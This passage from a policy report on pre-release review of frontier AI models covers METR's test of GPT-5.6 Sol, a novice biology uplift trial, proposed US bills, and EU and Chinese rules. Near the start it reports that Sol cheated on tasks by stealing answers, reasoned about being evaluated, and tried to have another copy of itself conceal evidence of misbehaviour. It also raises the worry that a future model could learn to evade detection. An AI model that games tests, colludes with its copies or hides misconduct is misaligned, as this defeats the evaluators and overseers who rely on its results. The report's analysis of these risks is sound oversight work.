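| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

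None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, though it may have been able to solve the task without cheating. Most real projects also have no hidden answer to steal. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. If a law required stronger safeguards for models with a time horizon above 50 hours, Sol would be below the threshold on METR's standard method and above it on the other two. Unless the regulator settled the scoring method in advance, the developer could dispute it afterwards.

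METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI. That may well be correct, but it is an expert judgement that relies partly on the developer's own data. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

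METR also saw Sol reason about being in an evaluation. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But OpenAI had told METR of cases where the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it could have learned to avoid detection. A tester who sees only a model's outputs can't tell whether it behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour better. METR thinks finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

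### Does a model that knows biology help a beginner?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do difficult work in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

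The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

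The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In groups of this size, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit. The researchers did this combined analysis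 after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

Hong and his colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Success rates were low, and the trial was too small to have more than about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Suppose the law blocks any model that at least doubles a beginner's chance of success at such a task. A regulator could not use these results to prove that the model does this. A developer could not use them to prove that it doesn't, because the interval extends well above 2. The model would therefore be released if the regulator had the burden of proof and blocked if the developer had it.

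Results from computer-based tests look much more alarming. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites another 2026 study in which beginners with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as beginners with only the internet. Participants in the laboratory trial also needed manual skills, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes.

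The trial does not show that current models are safe, because it tested models from mid-2025 and gave participants only four hours of training in using AI. Trained biologists might benefit much more because they can recognise a bad answer. Automation could also make manual skill less important. In *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. On the other hand, participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which are some of the hardest parts of a real attack.

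A trial like this takes months, and companies replace their models faster than that. A regulator would probably have to use computer-based tests for most decisions and run occasional laboratory trials to check how well those tests predict real performance.

### How much does a warning tell the regulator?

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 model in 50 is dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so only about 16% of the 116 flagged models would be dangerous. Of the 884 models that pass, 2 would be dangerous.

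The 16% figure depends heavily on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If 1 in 5 models were dangerous, 69% of the flagged models would be dangerous. A regulator should therefore worry more about the same warning as models become more capable.

A second, equally accurate test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table gives averages for the same 1,000 models.

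| Rule | Dangerous models stopped, out of 20 | Harmless models stopped, out of 980 | Share of stopped models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if the single test flags the model | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Stop only if both tests flag it | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |
| Stop if either test flags it | 19.8 | 186.2 | 10% |

Requiring two warnings removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but lets about two more dangerous models through.

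In practice, both tests may be wrong in the same cases. Two teams that use similar prompts will tend to miss the same abilities, and a model that detects one test may detect the other. If the tests always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing and the figure would stay at 16%. A regulator learns more from a different kind of test, such as a laboratory trial after a computer-based one, than from having another team repeat the first.

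### How certain should a regulator be?

A regulator does not need to think that a model is probably dangerous before holding it back. It depends on how costly the two possible mistakes are, wrongly releasing a dangerous model and wrongly holding a harmless one. On average, holding the model is better when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds

cost of wrongly holding ÷ (cost of wrongly holding + cost of wrongly releasing).

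If wrongly releasing a model is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, the bar for holding it back is a 1 ÷ 21 chance, or about 5%, that it is dangerous. The next table applies this bar to the invented test results. A model that fails one test and passes the other has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the same as before any testing, because the two results cancel out.

| Cost of a wrong release compared with a wrong hold | Hold if the chance of danger exceeds | One test, flagged (16%) | Two tests, both flagged (62%) | Two tests, one flagged (2%) |
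|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25% | Release | Hold | Release |
| 20 times | 4.8% | Hold | Hold | Release |
| 100 times | 1% | Hold | Hold | Hold |

In the last row, the regulator should also hold back every untested model, because its 2% chance of being dangerous is above the threshold. A model that has passed one test has about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous and can be released. This is an argument for compulsory testing when a mistake would do great harm, even if most models are harmless.

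The evidence needed to restrict a model should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. A weak warning can justify delaying a model for two weeks to run another test, because the delay does little harm, while refusing a model indefinitely should require much stronger evidence. Blocking a developer from publishing a model's weights should require less evidence, because a wrong release does more harm when nobody can reverse it. Blocking a model that defenders urgently need should require more. A single legal threshold for every form of release would be too strict in some of these cases and too lenient in others.

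### How much does this release add?

So far, "dangerous" has meant that the model could help someone do serious damage. Many developers and some legislators prefer to consider marginal risk, which is only the danger that the release adds.

How dangerous a new model appears depends on what it is compared with. Gupta and colleagues compared theirs with public tools such as a search engine, and Hong's team blocked all AI in its control group. These comparisons measure how much AI helps in total, so they overstate what a new release adds if a beginner can already download a capable open model. But a comparison with existing models doesn't show how far AI has already raised the risk. A trial could measure both by having one group use the internet alone, a second use the best open model already available, and a third use the new model. It would need more participants, and 153 were already too few.

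The FRONTIER Act takes the same middle course as California's SB-53, so a developer could use textbooks and websites as a baseline but not a competitor's model. Stelling and her co-authors found that several developers apply a more lenient test, measuring risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

Small increases in risk can add up quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new open-weight model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. If a regulator refuses only models that raise the chance of success by more than 20%, every model passes. After ten releases, the attacker's chance of success is 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though each decision looked reasonable.

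A regulator could instead measure every model against a fixed starting point and allow a total increase of, say, 50%. The first four releases would bring the increase to 46%, and the fifth would fail because it would bring the increase to 61%. The fifth developer could fairly complain that its model adds no more than each of the others did. Refusing its release would also prevent only the last step, because anyone who had downloaded the first four models would still have them.

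That complaint is weaker for models on the developers' own servers. As the total approaches the limit, a regulator could require every developer to strengthen its safeguards, including those on models already in use, so the burden would not fall entirely on the newest entrant. The regulator can't do this for open weights, so it has to consider the likely total before it allows the early releases, when each one still looks harmless on its own.

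## Who should decide, with what powers and by what deadline?

A standard of danger has little effect unless the law also specifies who applies it, by what deadline, and what happens if the decision is late or wrong. As of December 2026, no US statute gives officials a general power to examine a frontier model and refuse its release. Members of Congress have proposed several such powers, and their proposals divide the responsibilities very differently.

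None of these bills is close to becoming law. They lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will not have the two-thirds of each house needed to override a presidential veto. The bills are worth studying mainly as designs. The table compares three of them with rules that US states, the EU and China have already adopted.

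| Design | Who acts first | Who has to justify what | If the government does nothing | How a developer can challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (US bill) | The developer gives the NSA its model before release | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release after 30 days, or 60 if the NSA extends the review | No special route reported |
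| FRONTIER Act (US bill), emergency orders | The Commerce Secretary issues an order | The Secretary must justify the order | The release goes ahead | Expedited hearing, then the federal courts in Washington |
| Anthropic's draft (US) | The Commerce Department asks a federal judge to halt the model | The department must persuade the judge | The release goes ahead | In court, when the department applies |
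| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer publishes its safety policy and reports | The state must prove a violation to collect a fine | The release goes ahead | In court |
| EU AI Act | The developer assesses and documents its risks, and the Commission may investigate | The Commission must justify a restriction | Sales continue | The EU's Court of Justice |
| China's Interim Measures | The provider submits a security assessment and a filing before public launch | The provider must show that it meets the requirements | In practice, the launch waits | No special route in the Measures |

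### A review with a deadline

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to check the model for abilities that help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It could extend the review once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

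Under the bill, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. But the developer could go ahead if the government failed to finish its review in time, according to MeriTalk. The bill is much stronger than the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409, because a developer could not decline the review and a bad result would have consequences. However, it protects the public only if the NSA finishes its reviews on time.

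Suppose, with invented numbers, that the NSA has staff for five reviews at a time and each takes the full 60 days. It can finish about 30 a year. If developers submit 40 new or modified models, ten will be released without a completed review, and some of those may be dangerous. If each review takes only 30 days, the NSA can finish about 60 a year, enough to cover all 40. A developer could also use up the review period by answering questions slowly, so the period should start only when the NSA has a complete file.

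Under the opposite default, a model stays off the market until officials approve it, so they could block a release by doing nothing, without ever giving a reason that a court could examine. It seems better to choose the default by how easily a mistake can be corrected. Release by default is tolerable for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer could still withdraw access after a late NSA review. It is a poor default for open weights, which should wait for a decision, and the developer should be able to ask a court to order one once the deadline has passed.

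S.2938, a 2025 Senate bill, has a different weakness. As worded, it would let a developer release a model that tested badly, provided the developer cooperated fully with the government. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without meeting duties that include giving the government detailed information about it. Fines would be at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme.

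### An emergency order or a court case

The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on audits. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations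 would be crimes.

The government cut off Fable 5 on 12 June. Under the bill, a provisional order issued that day could have lasted until 27 July, well beyond the 18 days that the controls lasted, so the bill would not have made the government slower or weaker. But Anthropic would have known the reasons for the order and what it had to do, and the Secretary would have had to defend the order at a hearing. The weakness Amazon found probably would not have counted as an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would make such orders the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model on that ground, though a future administration might cite another, such as export control.

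The auditors have less power. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to continuously assess whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary. The emergency power would not apply if the organisation found that the risk was too high but not imminent, as it will be in many of the hard cases.

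Anthropic's draft also has a 72-hour rule for outside evaluators. After that, only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government would therefore have to win its case before the model came off the market, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows the model to be taken off the market first and the case argued later. Going to court need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. But the judge would have to rule on disputed test results without technical staff, and the department would have to present evidence it might have had for only a few days.

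Some senators also want the government to be able to block unsafe models. In September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let a company challenge a refusal in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. How much power the government would have was still under discussion.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The government would act later than under the other bills, because the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown once an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. This power would be a useful backstop for closed models, but it would not replace a decision before release.

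The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has the strictest default. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress failed to set up the agency, the pause would continue.

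### Fines instead of a veto

State laws leave the release decision to the developer and penalize it for breaking its commitments. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. Attorneys general in both states can sue for fines, but neither law lets an official block a model's release.

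Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). An annual audit can reveal that a company ignored its own policy, but it may well come months after the model went on sale, or after the company has replaced it. Under Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October, independent auditors would have to verify that a developer had met federal safeguards before it could release a covered model, MeriTalk reports. A private firm could then in effect block a release by refusing to sign.

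The states' role is also in dispute. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan has since been revising it to override only state laws less strict than the bill itself, Lau and colleagues write, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

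### The European Union and China

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model and its source code. If a test raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

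A developer that has done its paperwork can sell a model in the EU without approval or a waiting period, so a slow Commission does not delay anyone. The drawback is that the Commission's strongest power, recall, works best after release and has little effect on models with open weights. Developers must notify the Commission of models that will cross the compute threshold, which gives it an early warning. Whether officials use that time to look at a model before launch will depend largely on their staff and on how willing developers are to talk.

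China comes closest to requiring approval in practice. Officials use the security assessment and filing under the Interim Measures of 2023 to decide which chatbots the public may use, although the Measures call this a filing rather than a licence. The Measures set no deadline for the assessment, so the provider bears the consequences of any delay.

The Chinese assessment is weak evidence about how approval would work for the dangers discussed here. It deals heavily with prohibited content, including political content, which officials can check for by asking a model a long list of questions. Finding out whether a model can break into a well-defended network requires different and harder tests. China's example does show that a government can make companies wait, and that a broad power to refuse a release can be used to restrict political content.

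### Could governments approve models as they approve drugs?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) method would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a company must test its product and the regulator can use the results to decide whether the company may proceed to the next stage, such as selling it. On that definition, the American AI Security Act is approval regulation with a time limit, but S.2938 is not approval regulation, because a bad test result has no consequences under it.

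They argue that the tests and the veto strengthen each other. A company tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator's bar for release is probably higher than its own. It also has a reason to behave well for years, since most of its profit comes from new products that will need approval later. This second incentive should be stronger in AI, where a model can be out of date within months.

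In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make drug approval work and found that frontier AI met them poorly.

Drug approval relies on an identifiable product. A drug stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so a regulator can combine evidence from thousands of patients. An AI model changes whenever somebody retrains it or connects it to new tools, and a test of one version may be a poor guide to the next. Because developers now update their models constantly, drug-style approval probably suits AI less well than it did in 2024.

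The requirement for **an identifiable company** looks easier to meet in 2026. Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models, and regulators can readily identify all three. Carpenter and Ezell worried about firms that build on somebody else's model, which may lack the expertise or the access to test it. Drug law offers a partial answer. It holds the "sponsor" that submits the application responsible, even if another company discovered the drug. An AI law could likewise make whoever wants to release a model responsible for the evidence, although that would not help with an anonymous group that retrains open weights.

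Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong with a drug. Liver damage, for example, is common enough in trials for statisticians to estimate its probability. Nobody has comparable figures for catastrophic harm from AI, and some harms may be ones nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The evidence from 2026 also suggests that AI risks are hard to measure, since neither METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol nor the laboratory trial with beginners gave a clear answer.

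Outsiders can observe drug testing more easily than AI testing. A drug company registers its product before testing it on people, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in the trials, whereas AI developers do most of their testing in private. But drug regulators also lose sight of testing once they approve a drug and give up their leverage. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed only 26 of them five years later. This suggests that a regulator should require the important tests before release rather than accept promises to do them afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged to admit outside evaluators, which would help, but they can revise their pledges.

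A company can hardly sell a new medicine in secret, since insurers have to list it and doctors have to prescribe it. The owners of large data centres can likewise notice the training of a frontier model, because it takes so much computing. Cheap modifications and work in another country are much harder to see. An unreleased model can also be dangerous because thieves can copy its weights, while an unapproved drug that a company has shelved poses little danger to the public.

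Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend on an oligopoly, a market with only a few large companies, because officials can then watch them all. They see reasons to expect an oligopoly in AI, but also think falling costs might let in many smaller developers.

The top of the market is now concentrated, while open-weight models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by months. Concentration makes it practical to review the few leading models and would let a regulator learn about each company in depth, but it doesn't make catastrophic risk measurable. Carpenter and Ezell considered the greatest obstacle to be the lack of well-established indicators for such risks, together with the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions. Their conclusion that the conditions did not yet exist therefore still holds for full drug-style approval. It is now weaker for a short,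 compulsory review of a few companies' models that looks for specific abilities, especially in hacking, where tests are more advanced than in most other fields.

Carpenter and Ezell do not think the obstacles are permanent. The US government began in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them from the market. It started reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, but did not require proof that they worked until 1962. Each step relied on better science and followed a crisis. The Commission's new powers look rather like those the US government had in 1906. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that if regulators wait for experience to accumulate, the worst outcomes may leave no chance to apply the lesson.

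A review is also a greater burden in a fast-moving industry. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a 60-day review takes up a third of that time, unless it runs alongside the developer's own testing. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main expense in drug regulation is the tests, not the agency's decision. In AI, the wait for a decision may matter more.

### What might US courts allow?

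The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, so a developer that was not allowed to release its model might claim that the government had violated this right. The claim would depend partly on whether a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably protect the algorithms behind a model, which people write and read, but not its weights. They also expect courts to protect text that people use a model to write, without giving the model itself speech rights.

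The closest precedent is unsettled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a district court agreed that software could be speech. The appeal judges sided with him on source code, which people can read, but expressly left open the question of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. Mark and Scher overstate this ruling when they read it as rejecting protection for object code. The full appeal court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Weights resemble object code in that people cannot read them, but researchers study and discuss them, so a court could rule either way.

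If releasing a model is speech, a law that requires permission first is a "prior restraint", which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts are most hostile to direct bans on publication. Mark and Scher put secrecy orders for AI research in this category, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety to justify such an order. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licensing scheme for model releases more leniently, as an administrative restraint with procedural safeguards.

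In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to require a licence to show a film, but only with certain safeguards. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed period. To stop the film, the censor had to go to court and carry the burden of proof, and the court had to rule promptly. These safeguards come close to a checklist for the bills, though later decisions require less when permission does not depend on what the speaker wants to say.

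Anthropic's draft fits these conditions best, because the government has to go to court before it can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary, but the developer has to ask for a hearing. The American AI Security Act sets a fixed period of 60 days, though a court might not consider that short, and the act would be safer with a fast route to a judge. A law with no deadline would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge. An official who holds back a model because it can write working attacks also has a much stronger legal case than one who does so because they dislike its political answers.

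An agency also needs a clear mandate. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation would need a new statute. An administration that tried to require approval under its existing powers would probably lose in court, though it might delay several models first.

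Constitutional due process also requires the government to treat a developer fairly, usually by giving notice and a chance to respond, when it takes away something the developer is entitled to. Mark and Scher consider this a minor obstacle but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For example, a law could give a developer the right to release a model 30 days after submitting a complete file, unless the agency refuses in writing.

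This generally reassuring picture calls for some caution. Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. Their conclusions are predictions about how judges will extend old cases to a new technology, and a well-funded developer would have strong reason to challenge them in court.

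### Who has the staff and the clearances?

The NSA has skilled hackers, and its staff can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of real attacks. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But his bill also covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality, so the NSA would need help from other agencies.

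The civilian alternative is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which Congress has never formally authorised. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would authorise it and provide $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Authorisation would also give the centre a basis in statute. It now depends on the executive branch, which created it and has already renamed it, and the administration reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its assessments. That dependence makes it hard for CAISI to tell the administration something unwelcome.

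Close supervision of an industry can take a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds if not thousands of figures about each bank every quarter. Supervising frontier AI would take fewer people because there are far fewer companies, but regulators would need people whom those companies are also competing to hire.

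Few countries are well prepared. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed the readiness of 24 countries from public information. Most did relatively well on setting up institutions and worse on evaluating models and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how models are deployed. Because the assessment counts published arrangements, it may overrate countries that write good plans but don't carry them out. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and other companies that rules on releasing models would affect.

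Any reviewer will depend on the developer for most of its information, because the developer has the training records and usually chooses which tests to describe. The FRONTIER Act would let verification organisations see unredacted records at any time, which is better than METR's position with GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. Access alone is not enough, because a reviewer can only ask for records it suspects exist. Repeating a few of the developer's tests, chosen without warning, would take few resources and help the reviewer judge how far to trust the rest.

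### Capture and political misuse

A regulator may come to share the views of the companies it supervises, a problem known as regulatory capture. Its experts have often worked for those companies or hope to, and with only a few developers to supervise, its staff will know the people at each one. Having so few developers makes an approval system easier to run, but it also makes capture more likely.

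Private auditors have a more direct problem, because the developer hires and pays them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, tries to address this by barring a developer from using a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Licensed verification organisations would have to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the industry, and Congress's auditors would report on them every year.

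An organisation could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives it a reason to report problems, though perhaps also to list every conceivable flaw to avoid blame. But the developer would still choose the organisation. If only four developers were large enough to need one, an organisation that worked for two of them would lose half its clients by offending one. Having the Commerce Department assign organisations to developers would remove most of the pressure to please them.

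If the government decides, the opposite worry is that officials will use the power against companies they dislike. The worry has some basis, since a federal judge found in August that the Defense Department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss would issue the emergency orders and appoint the official who licenses the auditors. The bill's main protections are written reasons for the orders, expiry dates and court review. Congress would also receive every order. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the audit and reporting duties, so an administration friendly to a company could not quietly excuse it from them.

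An official can also abuse a power by not using it. The protections in these bills all apply when the government stops a model, but hardly any also apply when it lets a favoured company release a dangerous one. If a verification organisation warned the Commerce Secretary of an imminent catastrophe, the Secretary would have to consider an order but would not have to issue one. Requiring the Secretary to explain to Congress in writing any decision not to act on such a warning would take little work, and would give Congress a record to examine if the warning turned out to be right.

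## What does a consultation on release rules involve, step by step?

Even the most detailed bill now before Congress would leave an agency to decide many points, such as which tests to run and when the review period starts. The agency would normally decide them in implementing rules after a consultation, in which a public body asks for views on a proposed rule and considers them before it decides. The US government held no such consultation on its August 2026 framework. It took comments from a few developers and kept the text secret.

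The usual US procedure is notice-and-comment rulemaking. For example, suppose Congress passes a law that requires developers of the most capable models to submit them for review before release, and leaves the details to the Commerce Department.

### From statute to court

The department can regulate only as far as Congress has authorised it to, and statutes vary widely in how much they leave to the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* cites two extremes, a law that fixes pension insurance premiums to the dollar and one that gives the Agriculture Secretary little guidance beyond requiring that marketing be "orderly".

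Vague laws have become riskier for agencies. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026), the government now appears to win significantly fewer disputes over what a statute means. If Congress wrote only "highly capable models" into the law, a court might well reject the department's definition. Congress would do better to state the principle and expressly let the department update the numbers.

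The department collects information before it drafts anything. It can talk informally to people who know the subject, or publish an "advance notice of proposed rulemaking", which the Federal Register's *The Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes as a formal invitation to help shape the proposal. An advance notice makes sense because the department would not know some basic facts, such as how many models developers finish each year.

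The department then writes a draft and estimates its costs and benefits. Nobody can calculate the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe, but the department can work out how much the rule would have to lower the risk to justify its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviews cost developers and users $2 billion a year, and that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by at least 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost only $50 billion, it has to lower the chance by at least 4 points, which is much harder to believe. Commenters can dispute these figures only if the department publishes them.

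The draft next goes to the White House, where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) checks the analysis and whether the rule fits the president's priorities. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* gives a limit of 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and reports that OIRA most often approves a rule with changes. A draft can also fail to get past this stage. The public never had a chance to comment on a draft rule on AI chip exports that the Commerce Department sent to OIRA in late February 2026. The rule's entry later vanished from the tracking system without explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

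An order published in the Federal Register (2025) extended White House review of draft rules to independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary functions. Some people would prefer an independent commission for AI, partly to keep release decisions away from the president, but under this order the commission would still have to submit its draft rules to the White House.

After the review, the department publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal. The notice must cite the legal authority, set out the rule or describe the issues, and link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. Anyone may then send written comments. The law sets no length for the comment period, but agencies commonly allow at least 30 days. They put the comments and supporting documents in a public file called the docket.

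Staff read the comments and answer the significant ones, meaning those whose points could change the rule. The White House reviews the rule again, and the department then publishes the final text with its reasons. The rule normally can't take effect until at least 30 days later.

Opponents can then sue. A court can set the rule aside if it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers or violates a constitutional right, or if the agency skipped a required procedure. It can also order an agency to act if the agency has delayed unreasonably. Judges look in the agency's written replies to comments for evidence that it considered an objection.

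Agencies can skip the comment stage for "good cause", which courts interpret narrowly, and for rules on military or foreign affairs. They can also issue an interim final rule and take comments afterwards. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did this in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to AI chips. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule was due to take effect on 19 November, and comments close on 19 January 2027. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so comments go to an agency that did not draft it.

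This process applies to general rules. A decision about one model, like the directive against Fable 5, follows other procedures, and nobody would expect a public comment period for it. But a general rule can set out what officials must show before making such a decision.

### When a change needs a second round

An agency can change its proposal after consultation, since it would otherwise have no reason to read the comments. But US courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. The US Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Memorandum* (2024) explains that this means people affected by the rule should have anticipated the change and commented on it. Without this limit, an agency might publish a harmless proposal and then adopt a quite different rule that nobody had been able to criticise.

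In one case, the Agriculture Department reviewed which foods a nutrition programme for mothers and small children would pay for. Its proposal discussed the sugar in several foods and kept flavoured milk on the list. After some commenters objected to flavoured milk, the department removed it. A court found that the proposal gave inadequate notice, because chocolate manufacturers had no reason to think flavoured milk needed defending.

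A dispute about lead in workplace air was a much closer case. The regulator proposed a limit of 100 micrograms per cubic metre and adopted 50. Most of the judges accepted this because the regulator had asked in its proposal whether 100 left an adequate margin of safety. A dissenting judge called that absurd, since nobody had submitted evidence on whether industry could afford to meet a limit of 50.

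The table applies these cases to the imagined release rule. The last column is a prediction, since courts judge each notice on its own wording.

| What the proposal contains | What the final rule contains | Is a second round needed? |
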